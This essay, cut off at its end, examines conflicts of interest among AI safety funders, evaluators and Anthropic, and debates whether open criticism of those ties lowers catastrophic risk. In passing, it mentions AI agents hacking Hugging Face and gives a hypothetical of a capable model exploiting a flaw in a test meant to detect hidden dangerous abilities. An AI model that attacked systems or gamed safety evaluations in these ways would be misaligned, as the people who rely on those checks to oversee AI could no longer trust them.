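# Conflicts of interest in AI safety organisations: does open criticism raise or lower catastrophic risk?

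## Who is conflicted, and what the dispute is about

A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge impartially but also have a personal, financial or professional stake in the result. A judge who owns shares in a company that appears in her court has a conflict from the moment the case reaches her, even if she goes on to rule fairly. Whether she ruled fairly is usually harder to establish than whether she had a conflict, because a biased ruling and an honest mistake look much the same from outside. Professions therefore tend to base their rules on the position a person is in. They ask for disclosure (telling others about the conflict, either inside an organisation or in public) or recusal (stepping out of the decision).

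Such positions are common in AI safety. An AI safety organisation is a nonprofit, funder, evaluator or company team whose stated purpose is to reduce severe risks from AI. Many have ties to frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. Much of the field's early money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's first employees also came from EA. People who once shared offices and houses now build the models, test them, or pay for research on their dangers.

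People in the AI safety community disagree about how openly to discuss these conflicts of interest. Some think open criticism helps prevent disaster, while others think it drives away good people, wastes effort and gives opponents of safety work arguments to use against it.

### Five kinds of tie

Equity is the most direct conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic and was a non-voting observer on its board. He is also the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). In early 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put the stake at $500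 million; a year later it was worth billions. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so it is not publicly known whether it is Good Ventures, their foundation. The foundation's 2024 tax filing, summarised in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, shows $7.94 billion in assets but predates the transfer.

The transfer took away the couple's personal profit but left the charitable interest, since the nonprofit will have more to spend if Anthropic's shares rise. Despite that interest, Moskovitz told the Times when the company went public that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

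Grants create a stake for the recipient. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and its main donors are Moskovitz and Tuna. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) examined where the new Anthropic fortunes might go, and Coefficient Giving was one of the likely destinations. The article disclosed the funding in the text. It also disclosed a donation to its publisher from Longview Philanthropy, another likely destination, though the editors added that line after publication.

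Both the jobs people have held and the jobs they want can create conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving funds MATS, a training programme for young safety researchers, and Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind among the places where alumni of such programmes work. A trainee who hopes to join Anthropic has a reason to be polite about the company. Anthropic also recruits in the same circles. Nearly 30 of its employees, including three recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, according to Transformer.

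The best-known family tie belongs to Holden Karnofsky. He has said publicly that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and that through her he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, where she used to work. Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* describes how he co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and then co-founded and led Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is the field's largest funder. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He later worked at the Carnegie Endowment, where he wrote about voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Anthropic did not announce the hire; *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) broke the news a month later. He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing severe risks from its models, and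 led the rewrite that the company published in February 2026. These ties explain why someone might question his decisions, but they don't show that he decided anything wrongly.

Friendship is the hardest tie to document because it involves no shares or contracts, and most friendships in the field have no public record. Karnofsky once shared a house with Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and Anthropic's chief executive, and Open Philanthropy disclosed this when it made a grant to OpenAI in 2017.

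### Money and votes in late 2026

Anthropic's stock market listing changed the scale of these conflicts of interest. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17 and stood at $87.64 on 23 November.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. In early spring, Transformer valued that pledge at $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) then put the value at $112 billion at the listing price. The estimated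 value tripled in about nine months, although the founders had not promised more. The pledges are not binding; Anthropic's prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the recipients, the amounts or the timing. Most of their shares are locked up for up to a year.

Two other sources of charitable money are larger in total and somewhat more certain. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a company-owned Public Benefit Fund. About half of its staff also take part in a programme to pledge shares to charity, with the company adding up to three for each one pledged. Canelakes cites an estimate of $156 billion for the fund, the staff pledges and the match together at $95 a share, and recalculates it as $144 billion at $87.64. Each dollar on the share price therefore adds roughly $1.6 billion for charity,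 not counting the founders' pledge. Any safety nonprofit that hopes for some of this money now has a reason, however weak, to want Anthropic's shares to do well, though much of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI.

Voting power is more concentrated than ownership. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company of the seven founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and Anthropic describes its members as "financially disinterested trustees". Anthropic thus treats having no stake as a qualification for overseeing the company, which concedes the general point that a stake creates a conflict. It is less certain how far the trust can restrain the founders, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that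 founders and employees acting together can overrule it. Charities that own shares do little to offset the founders' power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that two of them have signed irrevocable proxies that give their votes to Dario Amodei.

### Who pays for safety work, and who checks whom

Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it and Good Ventures supply "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", but it has not published a percentage. The best available estimate comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for grant-seekers, which counted $400 million in AI safety grants on Coefficient Giving's public lists for 2025. The other funders in the digest add up to roughly $150 million, which would give Coefficient Giving a little over 70% of the total. This figure is rough because the count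 includes some money twice, where funders give to one another, and leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving did not publish.

Coefficient Giving's staff expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone in 2026, according to their recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Its share of the field's funding may still fall to about 56%, on the digest's projections, because other funders are growing faster. One of them is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. In the same projections, the foundation's spending on the field rises from nothing in 2025 to $250 million. The field is becoming less dependent on the couple behind Good Ventures and more dependent on fortunes that rise and fall with the AI companies.

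Independent evaluators, the outside bodies that test models or review a company's safety claims, have such ties too. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, to help analyse the breach. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Coefficient Giving's main donors were early backers of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival. These ties are not evidence that Redwood skewed its analysis. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less at stake in the companies' quarrels than they do.

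Anthropic's February 2026 policy recommends that companies commission outside reviews of their safety claims from bodies with no financial interest in the company. In a post that Transformer quotes, Karnofsky himself pointed out that many Anthropic employees move in AI safety circles and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. An evaluator can refuse such gifts, and METR, one of the best known, turns down money from AI companies and their executives. But refusing gifts does not stop an evaluator from sharing the company's worldview or hoping to work there later.

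### Influence without much of a check

Critics say that these actors have a lot of influence and little accountability, and this is largely true of private funders. Voters can remove a government that spends badly and customers can leave a bad shop, but a funder's applicants want the next grant, so they are poorly placed to complain. No regulator reviews whether a foundation's grants make AI safer. Individual staff also control large sums. In a post for applicants to its grantmaking jobs, Coefficient Giving said that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and might move more than $100 million. It also listed access to private information about grantees as one of the organisation's advantages. That access probably is an advantage, but outsiders cannot easily check the judgements that rest on it.

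Berger sees the same independence as the reason to have philanthropy. He told Smith that philanthropy should fund work with a strong ethical case that neither a majority of voters nor a market would support, and AI safety ten years ago was that kind of work. A funder that had to please voters in 2015 would be unlikely to have spent money on the risk of rogue AI. But the freedom that let Open Philanthropy fund this work early would also have let it be wrong for a long time without anyone stopping it. Coefficient Giving admits to one such lapse. It was slow to see that better models had made technical safety research more worthwhile.

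Funders and AI companies face some accountability. American foundations file public tax returns, Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, and it has asked other donors to enter the field and correct its blind spots. Many of its leading grantees want no single donor to supply more than half of their budget. The companies answer to customers, courts and, in Anthropic's case, the securities regulator. Few outside bodies, if any, have both the power and the duty to examine whether a funder's or an evaluator's ties have biased its judgement. That leaves much of this scrutiny to colleagues, journalists and rivals, so it matters whether they feel free to raise concerns.

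### How criticism goes missing

Suppression here means anything that keeps criticism from being voiced, whether or not anyone intended it. It can take several forms:

- A contract can forbid criticism outright. A non-disparagement clause bars someone from criticising an employer or former employer, and a confidentiality agreement can have much the same effect by putting the evidence off limits.
- A funder can refuse or end a grant, and a grantee who merely fears this may go quiet unprompted. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of denying her group money because it serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal can have many other causes, and outsiders can rarely tell which one applied.
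- A company can withdraw access. An evaluator that loses early use of the models or contact with the staff may have little left to evaluate.
- Employers can pass over a known critic, which weighs most on people at the start of a career.
- Friends and colleagues can impose social penalties, from a reputation for disloyalty to invitations that stop coming.
- People can censor themselves. They foresee one of these costs and say nothing, so there is no event for anyone to point to afterwards.

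Arguing back does not count as suppression under this definition, even if it feels that way to the critic. Neither does asking a critic to take a complaint to the board before publishing it, as long as the complaint then reaches people who can act on it.

### The question

The dispute is about whether silence about these ties makes catastrophe more or less likely than open discussion does. Catastrophe here means anything from harm to a large part of humanity up to extinction. The comparison holds the ties themselves fixed, since Karnofsky's marriage and Moskovitz's investment exist whether or not anyone mentions them. A person can think the investment was wise and still want people to discuss it.

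The question also leaves out some serious moral positions, because they do not bear on whether the risk goes up or down. For example, someone may believe that the public has a right to know about a conflict even if disclosing it does no good, or that exposing a colleague's private life is wrong even if it helps.

The dispute is about the effect of somewhat more or less criticism, especially from people who depend on the funders and companies they would be criticising. People already criticise the companies loudly. In November 2026 more than 100 protesters, including a former Anthropic researcher, stood outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Nolan quotes a former OpenAI safety researcher saying that many colleagues think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A single act of silence can raise the risk by hiding a weak evaluation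 and lower it by keeping a good researcher in the field, so the net effect depends on which is larger.

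## The case that open criticism is a safeguard

Defenders of open criticism usually want only some people to be criticised more. For example, in October 2024 a user called sapphire commented on Holly Elmore's *Criticism is sanctified in EA* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The post complains that the movement protects critics and punishes people who try to get things done. Sapphire thought effective altruists had trusted their leaders far too much and had been far too hard on ordinary members with projects of their own. "Criticism of the locally powerful is undersupplied," sapphire wrote, while "random people" get too much of it.

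Sapphire pointed to Karnofsky's marriage and Moskovitz's financial ties to the AI industry. Karnofsky had strongly influenced EA's approach to AI policy, and anyone who relied on EA money needed courage to criticise Moskovitz. Sapphire had also once applied to the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. While FTX was running an enormous fraud, the fund's staff asked about far-fetched ways the project might do harm.

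Criticism might be scarce where it is most useful. Attacking a stranger's small project carries very little risk, but people who criticise the field's main funder risk their next grant, and if they are right, most of the benefit goes to others. But the funder's mistakes matter more. A bad small grant might waste $50,000, whereas one mistaken belief at Coefficient Giving could affect a large part of its yearly grants.

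About ten EAs, most of whom worked on existential risk, had described a similar pattern in *Doing EA Better*, an anonymous post from early 2023. They thought the movement welcomed "shallow" critiques, such as a proposal to rate an intervention 12% higher, and resisted "deep" ones, which question basic assumptions or prominent people. They also thought some EA beliefs matched donors' interests suspiciously well. Much of their evidence was personal experience, which outsiders cannot check.

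Sapphire also made the bolder claim that these conflicts of interest explain a lot about EA's "strange approach" to AI policy. The only evidence for this in the comment is the ties themselves, and people without such ties have reached the same policy views. But there can be too little criticism of the powerful even if that claim is wrong.

### Critics in place of fact-checkers

Another user in the same thread, titotal, defended criticism because EA has little else to catch its errors. Scientific journals use peer review, Wikipedia asks for sources, and newspapers employ fact-checkers. All of these fail at times, but each gives someone the job of checking claims. On the forum, a mistake gets caught only if a reader happens to look closely enough to find it and bothers to write about it. If nobody does, titotal warned, false claims become accepted and start to influence how millions of dollars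 are spent.

AI safety has somewhat more checking than this suggests, since many of its researchers publish at academic conferences. But conference reviewers assess a paper's methods, and no equivalent reviewer checks a funder's decision to back one research group over another, or a company's private argument that its model is safe to release. These are also the judgements that conflicts of interest are most likely to affect.

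Titotal was writing about errors in general, so the argument needs one more step to cover conflicts of interest. Readers do not have time to check everything. If they know that a grantmaker is married to a board member of the organisation receiving the grant, they know to check that grant more closely. Without that knowledge they may never check it, however free they are to criticise.

Lorenzo Buonanno, a forum moderator writing in a personal capacity, replied that a community can ask for better criticism without leaving itself defenceless. That seems right, and it is compatible with titotal's argument, since a community can reject careless critics and still need critics.

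### How gifts could shape oversight

Sapphire and titotal both wrote about individual decisions. In March 2026, an essay on the same forum described the problem as one that could arise without anyone making an improper decision. Its author compared the situation to Moloch, the blogger Scott Alexander's name for competitive traps that lead to results nobody wants. The author admitted that the comparison was loose, because EA is a cooperative community that may have drifted into a trap together.

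The argument has several links:

1. EA's method for ranking problems put AI safety near the top.
2. People who accepted that ranking went to work at AI companies.
3. Some of those companies, above all Anthropic, became enormously valuable and made their staff rich.
4. The staff now give to charity, often through advisers and funds that EA built.
5. The recipients include organisations that evaluate and oversee the same companies.

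Each link is plausible, and most are well documented. The author draws a more contentious conclusion from them, which is that donors who work at Anthropic will tend to favour evaluations that feed into Anthropic's own safety policy, research that improves its models, and proposals for regulation that leave room for it to operate. The author expects them to be less keen on groups that want Anthropic to slow down, stop or submit to outside authority, such as PauseAI, some versions of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and perhaps the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. On this argument, the organisations these donors favour grow over time and the others do not, without anyone having to give instructions.

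For this to work, the donors only need to lean the same way on average. The author expects them to, because they share an employer, friends, sources of information and a financial interest. A reader added, and the author accepted, that Anthropic also selects for certain beliefs when it hires, so some of the agreement exists before anyone starts work there.

The author thought the weakest step in the argument was the one from many separate preferences to capture, where an overseer can no longer reach findings that hurt those it oversees. The essay also lists forces that work against capture. Governments have set up and funded their own AI safety institutes, and older foundations such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan have begun to fund work on AI. The author did not know what conflict-of-interest rules the EA funders already had, and acknowledged that good rules might prevent much of the effect.

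To make the worry testable, the author offered three predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will become a dominant share of AI safety nonprofit funding, which the author put at more than 40%.
- Organisations that have called for binding limits on frontier AI will see their funding grow more slowly than the field's average.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial government or other non-industry money.

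The author would admit being wrong if both more than half of the field's money came from non-industry sources and if safety organisations' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The 40% threshold looks easier to reach now than it did in March, because Anthropic's valuation has roughly quadrupled since then. The field's known funders gave roughly $550 million in 2025. If they kept giving that much, donors with Anthropic money would need to add about $370 million a year to reach 40%. That is about 0.25% of the $144 billion in the company's charitable fund, staff pledges and matching shares. Even if the other funders gave $1.5 billion a year, $1 billion from donors with Anthropic money would be enough.

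However, crossing that line would show only that the money had arrived, not that it had changed anyone's findings. The prediction about groups that want binding limits comes closer to testing capture, but those groups could also grow slowly because they are badly run or their proposals are unpopular. The author called the predictions directional and said no single one would settle the matter. The predictions also leave some terms open. For example, it is unclear whether Coefficient Giving counts as a non-industry source now that its main donors' Anthropic stake sits in a nonprofit.

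### Is this just a community funding what it believes in?

One objection is that people are supposed to fund causes they believe in. Vegetarians give to vegetarian societies, and nobody calls those societies captured. Anthropic's staff believe that AI is dangerous and that careful companies should build it, so it is hardly sinister for them to fund people who agree.

The essay anticipates this, arguing that funding becomes capture when it damages the recipient's ability to produce findings that threaten the funder, whether or not the recipient currently needs that ability. It draws a comparison with a drug company that pays for the institute that evaluates its drugs. The drugs may be good and the scientists honest, but patients still need the institute to be able to announce that a drug doesn't work.

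This answer works for much of the field, but not for the organisations that critics should worry about most. A vegetarian society has no duty to judge meat impartially, and a research group that looks for ways to make models more honest has no duty to judge Anthropic impartially. Such groups can take money from people who share their beliefs without a conflict of interest, although their donors' beliefs will still affect which research gets done. But an evaluator that reviews Anthropic's safety claims does have a duty to judge impartially, as does a grantmaker that decides which evaluators survive.

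If capture is defined by capacity, outsiders will struggle to detect it, because they cannot see a capacity that nobody uses. The author suggests asking whether the community could fund work that seriously threatened its most powerful members' finances. According to the author, a captured community would answer that it would never need to, because those members have good aims. But a healthy community with well-meaning members might give the same answer. Better evidence would be a case where an evaluator published something that cost its donors money and then kept its funding.

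The argument also supports other remedies at least as strongly as it supports criticism. If the problem is too many donors with the same stake, money from governments and unrelated foundations would address it more directly. Criticism can start immediately and requires few resources, but it can also have no effect. One long-time forum reader, replying to the essay, estimated that similar posts appeared about once a month, collected 20 to 50 upvotes, and almost never drew a response from anyone powerful.

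### Why catastrophe makes errors harder to catch

Conflicts of interest also exist in medicine, climate policy and any other field where people are paid for their judgement. Supporters of open criticism think they are a worse problem in work on catastrophic risk, because events are less likely to reveal a mistake in time for people to correct it.

A charity that hands out malaria nets can count the nets and track malaria deaths. If the programme doesn't work, the figures should eventually show it, even if every donor and employee wants it to succeed. AI safety has some feedback of this kind. Researchers can measure how often a model deceives its users, and incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show what AI agents can already do. But the field is mainly concerned with systems more capable than today's and disasters that have not yet happened, so the first unmistakable sign that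 a safety plan has failed could be the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

Suppose evaluators come to trust a test for whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities, but the test has a flaw that only a very capable model could exploit. Company after company runs its models through the test, and nothing goes wrong because none of the models is capable enough yet. Each pass makes people more confident in the test. In aviation, a faulty inspection method would probably show up in a few accidents, terrible but limited. The results of this test would keep looking good until a model could exploit the flaw, and by then it would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

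In the meantime the field has to rely on expert opinion, and many of the experts work at AI companies or depend on the same few funders. The essay connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If "high-impact safety work" means whatever the recognised experts approve of, people who need grants will learn to aim for that approval. A shared mistake could then last a long time. People with different interests would be among the few in a position to notice it, but this would help only if they could speak and someone listened.

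This argument seems to deserve real weight, but the lack of early results also hides critics' mistakes, such as wrongly persuading a funder to drop a good evaluator. The argument is therefore a reason to value independent disagreement more, but not to think any particular critic is more likely to be right. It most strongly supports criticism that other people can check, such as claims about a named tie, the size of a grant or a specific flaw in a test.

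### Two anonymous reviews

In 2023 an anonymous account called Omega published a series, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, about organisations with more than $10 million a year in funding. The contributors included a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a community member without a technical background. They wanted to sign their names but thought it would be professionally unwise.

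They began at the end of March with Redwood Research, the nonprofit that OpenAI would later bring in after the Hugging Face attack. Redwood had started in 2021 and had received just over $21 million, of which $20 million came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The reviewers set out the ties between the two organisations:

- One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's four-person board.
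- Another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker.
- Two of Redwood's leaders had, or had once had, relationships with a different grantmaker there.
- Many Open Philanthropy staff worked in an office that Redwood ran, called Constellation, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space.

The reviewers suggested that poorly controlled conflicts of interest "might be partly responsible" for so much money going to such a young organisation. Redwood's first grant was for $10 million, when it had little to show beyond its founders' reputations. The reviewers also suggested that the ties could weaken outside scrutiny, because Open Philanthropy could learn about Redwood's work through personal connections and Redwood therefore had little need to publish results for its main funder. Without published results, nobody else could judge whether the grants had been wise. The review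 also criticised Redwood's research output, its shortage of senior researchers and its treatment of staff.

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, thanked the reviewers and agreed with much of their criticism. He thought Redwood's worst mistake was growing too quickly, and he regretted that this had given some employees a bad experience. He defended the research, especially causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of how a model works. One reader pointed out that he did not address the ties to Open Philanthropy. Another asked who was involved and whether their relationships had overlapped with the funding decisions.

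Thomas replied that Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both then at Open Philanthropy, had warned him several times about growing too fast. This complicates the idea that the funder was too close to Redwood to see its problems. Their closeness had not stopped them from criticising Redwood in private, and may have helped them see the problem. But Redwood expanded despite the private warnings.

It is hard to show that the public review changed Redwood, because the reviewers had heard that its leaders were already changing who managed the researchers and how they dismissed people. The review more clearly affected what people knew. A former employee learned that others had also had bad experiences there. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, vouched for its chief technology officer, and some of the reviewers raised their opinion of the officer. The public thread also included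 an exchange that might otherwise have stayed private. Steinhardt complained that Open Philanthropy had neglected promising academics, and one of its grantmakers replied, regretting not having contacted some of them sooner and planning to speak to several in the following months.

The second review, in June, went much less smoothly. It covered Conjecture, a London company that had raised about $10 million, mostly from venture capitalists. The conflict of interest was between the investors' desire for profit and the company's stated mission of safety. The founders controlled most of the votes, and the investors owned about a third of the company. The reviewers suggested giving control to an independent board once the company passed a certain value or showed signs of nearing very advanced AI. They also called Conjecture's research poor and accused its chief executive, Connor Leahy, of presenting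 the company differently to different audiences. That accusation relied on confidential sources, so readers had no good way to assess it.

Conjecture's leaders called the review a "hit piece" and said it drew on confidential discussions with grantmakers in 2022. They declined to answer it point by point but offered to debate in public. The reviewers replied that more than 90% of it came from public information and their own impressions, but they removed some details. After readers objected to their advice against working at Conjecture, they narrowed it and described the few people the company might suit. One of the sharpest objectors came to think the advice was justified but badly worded.

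The series stopped there. Omega, in *Brief reflections on the Conjecture post and it's reception*, described the days afterwards as "pretty tough" and felt that some commenters had assumed the reviewers were being deceptive. Buonanno later gave this assumption of bad faith as one reason the series ended. Lack of time was probably another. The work was unpaid and had taken many weekends, the technical co-author had little time to spare, and Omega found it hard to recruit anyone else for anonymous work that was likely to draw attacks. A post on *Omega's Shortform* mentioned only a "short break".

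Some people who thought the reviews were wrong still wanted more of them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Omega that he disagreed quite strongly with both reviews, but that after FTX he wanted more people to "poke at organizations in the space". The reviewers covered a nonprofit with about ten researchers and a start-up with about twenty staff. They stopped before reaching the organisations with the most power, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, which they had planned to review next.

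## The case that criticism demoralises and misfires

The people behind Omega stopped reviewing AI safety labs partly because readers assumed they were acting in bad faith. Elmore thinks that people who run projects are often treated this way, and that nobody keeps track of the harm this does. In her October 2024 post, she asked effective altruists to judge criticism the way they judge charities, by how much good they expect it to do.

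She started from a short post by another forum user, Lizka, who had written that doing anything is really hard and that the people who try get too little appreciation. Lizka thought that leading a project or arguing in public serves others but exposes people to stressful criticism, which puts them off. Answering critics takes time and isn't always worth it. Some critics dislike a project for reasons they don't state, or just want to vent.

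Elmore thought EA and the overlapping rationalist community on LessWrong treat criticism as a "deontic good", something right to do whatever the consequences. This makes it safer to criticise a project than to run one. But critics are sometimes wrong, or right about something too small to justify the interruption. People who give in to bad criticism can do worse than if they had never read it.

She compared this to a familiar problem in charity. Donors hesitate to move their money from Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, to the Against Malaria Foundation, because they can picture the child who loses out but not the children the nets would save. Similarly, everyone can see when a project leader ignores a critic, which looks bad, but nobody sees the grant the leader felt too foolish to apply for or the useful but unfashionable career someone dropped.

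Elmore wanted people to ask whether a given piece of criticism would do more good than harm. She was not asking critics to stay silent, and she has publicly criticised Coefficient Giving herself.

Whether answering criticism is worthwhile can depend on who is criticised. Suppose, for illustration, that a team needs 50 hours to read and answer a serious critique, and one critique in ten is right about something important. If a correct critique saves a small project 200 hours of wasted work, the average benefit per critique is 20 hours, less than the time spent answering it. If it saves a large funder's grantees 2,000 hours, the average benefit is 200 hours, and answering is well worth the time. So Elmore's test can support sapphire's call for more criticism of the powerful.

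The test also has to include benefits that nobody sees. For example, a grantmaker who expects outsiders to examine a decision may check it twice and avoid a mistake.

Ben Millwood, another forum user, doubted that EA had too much criticism. He pointed out that most of the movement's criticism happens on the forum while most of its work happens elsewhere, so anyone who knows EA mainly through the forum will get a distorted picture. He also disagreed with a commenter who thought critics gained more status than people who did things, saying that the most prestigious people he could think of in EA had all gained their prestige by doing something. His point about the forum seems right, but it doesn't answer Elmore's complaint about the quality of the criticism.

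### People stop trying

Criticism can make people give up. Sapphire agreed that attacking ordinary members who are trying to do a good job is "completely demotivating". Lorenzo Buonanno, the forum moderator, feared that the forum was encouraging "enlightened immobilism", in which anyone who proposes a change gets shot down and the status quo persists by default.

For example, he said that the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, had stopped writing criticism of the charity evaluator GiveWell, partly because some of the responses were personal attacks. He said Elmore herself now mostly stayed off the forum, partly because of the poor-quality criticism she received there.

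Omega and the Happier Lives Institute were critics themselves, so harsh criticism had driven away people who were doing the checking that defenders of open criticism want more of. Even someone who cares only about catching errors therefore has a reason to care about how people treat each other on the forum.

Buonanno's remedy was better criticism. He had once believed that technical excellence required some callousness, like that of the famously rude software engineer Linus Torvalds, but he changed his mind after watching very competent people criticise each other constructively. He expected higher standards to bring more discussion overall, especially from experienced professionals with different views. He also quoted another user, Aaron Gertler, who wanted kinder criticism but worried that pushing for kindness might lead to less criticism.

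Millwood thought tone could only achieve so much. It hurts to be wrong, and it hurts more to hear it from other people, especially without warning. Hostility makes the pain much worse, but even a perfectly fair critic will cause some. He wanted "better indicators of disease" than people feeling hurt when others dislike their work.

Elmore replied that the problem was the community's incentives, not her hurt feelings. Critics, she said, only had to act as referees and notice imperfections, and the community rewarded them for it. She compared this to judging charities by their overheads, which are easy to measure but a poor guide to how much good a charity does.

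If Millwood is right, the field will lose some people to any amount of criticism, however polite, so the choice of target matters more.

### Openness becomes a liability

Criticism can also make organisations more secretive. Buonanno quoted Dustin Moskovitz, who described the attitude in EA communities as "give an inch, fight a mile" and said he would choose to be "less legible" instead. Moskovitz also said that "they" wrote less on the forum because of attacks from EAs, though Buonanno wasn't sure which of Moskovitz's organisations "they" referred to.

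The most serious harm from criticising conflicts of interest may be that it gives people a reason to hide them. Outsiders often learn about a tie only because someone chose to disclose it. When Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky had once shared a house with Dario Amodei, it gave its critics a fact to use against it, which a funder that kept such ties private would not have done.

Aiming criticism at the powerful doesn't avoid this problem, and may make it worse. A small charity has to explain itself to get grants, but a billionaire giving away his own money can stop explaining. Another commenter, Davis Kingsley, complained that Good Ventures had recently withdrawn from several causes and refused to say publicly what all of them were. He didn't show that fear of criticism was the reason, but such secrecy causes suspicion, which leads to more criticism.

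Moskovitz's remark is one person's account of his own motives, and it is hard to know what he would have published if people had been kinder. The remark also supports mandatory disclosure, since people can't quietly stop disclosing if someone else enforces the rules.

### Time goes to rebuttal

Elmore used "hot spikies" for the feeling of being under attack, which brings an urge to answer. The term is a counterpart to "warm fuzzies", which effective altruists use for the pleasant feeling of doing an obviously kind deed. Both feelings are poor guides to how to spend time. Answering a critic feels urgent and, on a public forum, looks like important work, even when it would be better to carry on with the project. Elmore said she would probably not reply to comments on her post, but she replied to Millwood four weeks later.

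A user called RobertM objected to her claim that LessWrong treats all criticism as good. The site's administrators and other members had spent many hundreds of hours arguing with a few users about whether their style of criticism did more good than harm. These arguments show that LessWrong weighs the downsides of criticism, but also how large those downsides can get. RobertM thought EA gave too much attention to bad criticism and too little to good criticism, and that no change in the total amount would fix both.

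Ebenezer Dukakis suggested a less time-consuming way to decide how to respond to a critique. Someone can write a critique of anything, so a funder learns very little from the fact that one exists. A neutral person could judge whether it is stronger than the average critique of an EA project, and the funder could reconsider the project if it is. Someone would still have to read the critique, but the project's staff wouldn't have to stop work to rebut it.

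### Shaming the companies that feel shame

In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander applied a similar worry to AI companies in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, on Astral Codex Ten. Many readers had asked him why the safety movement didn't treat AI companies as opponents. He imagined a world where oil companies and environmentalists went to the same parties, and said AI safety already worked like that.

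He answered that a campaign to shame AI companies would most harm those "most capable of feeling shame". At the time he thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff mixed with safety researchers and took their arguments seriously. If their leaders slowed down, or their employees quit in protest, the lead would pass to companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook. He asked whether readers would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048.

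He also thought the safety movement had a lot to lose. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but they might come to see the movement as Texas oilmen see environmentalists if it declared war on their employers. And friendly companies might later help to draft regulation or agree to slow down together.

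The argument depends on how long the delay would be and how much less careful the new leader is. Alexander admitted that his dates were made up. He wrote that if the real choice was between 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of safety research might be worth having even with a careless company in the lead.

It also depends on whether shaming slows only the companies that care about it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists Alexander's point among the reasons people give for not trying to slow AI down. But *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, an essay on the EA Forum, predicts that a public backlash could stigmatise AI researchers, companies and investors everywhere. Even a company that ignores criticism needs staff and money, so a stigma that wide could slow it too. This is a forecast, and it relies on a global movement much larger than anything the safety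 community could organise by itself.

The three companies Alexander named still build the most capable models, despite four years of public criticism. This is only weak evidence against him, because the criticism may have been too mild to slow them down.

His argument is also less worrying for criticism of conflicts of interest than for a campaign against building AI. A careful company could disclose a tie or keep someone out of a decision, as critics ask, and barely slow its research, but it would lose its lead if it met a demand to stop building AI. Still, he is right that criticism has uneven effects. A funder that publishes its grants and cares what safety researchers think will feel criticism of its ties much more than a donor who does neither.

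### The Nonlinear affair

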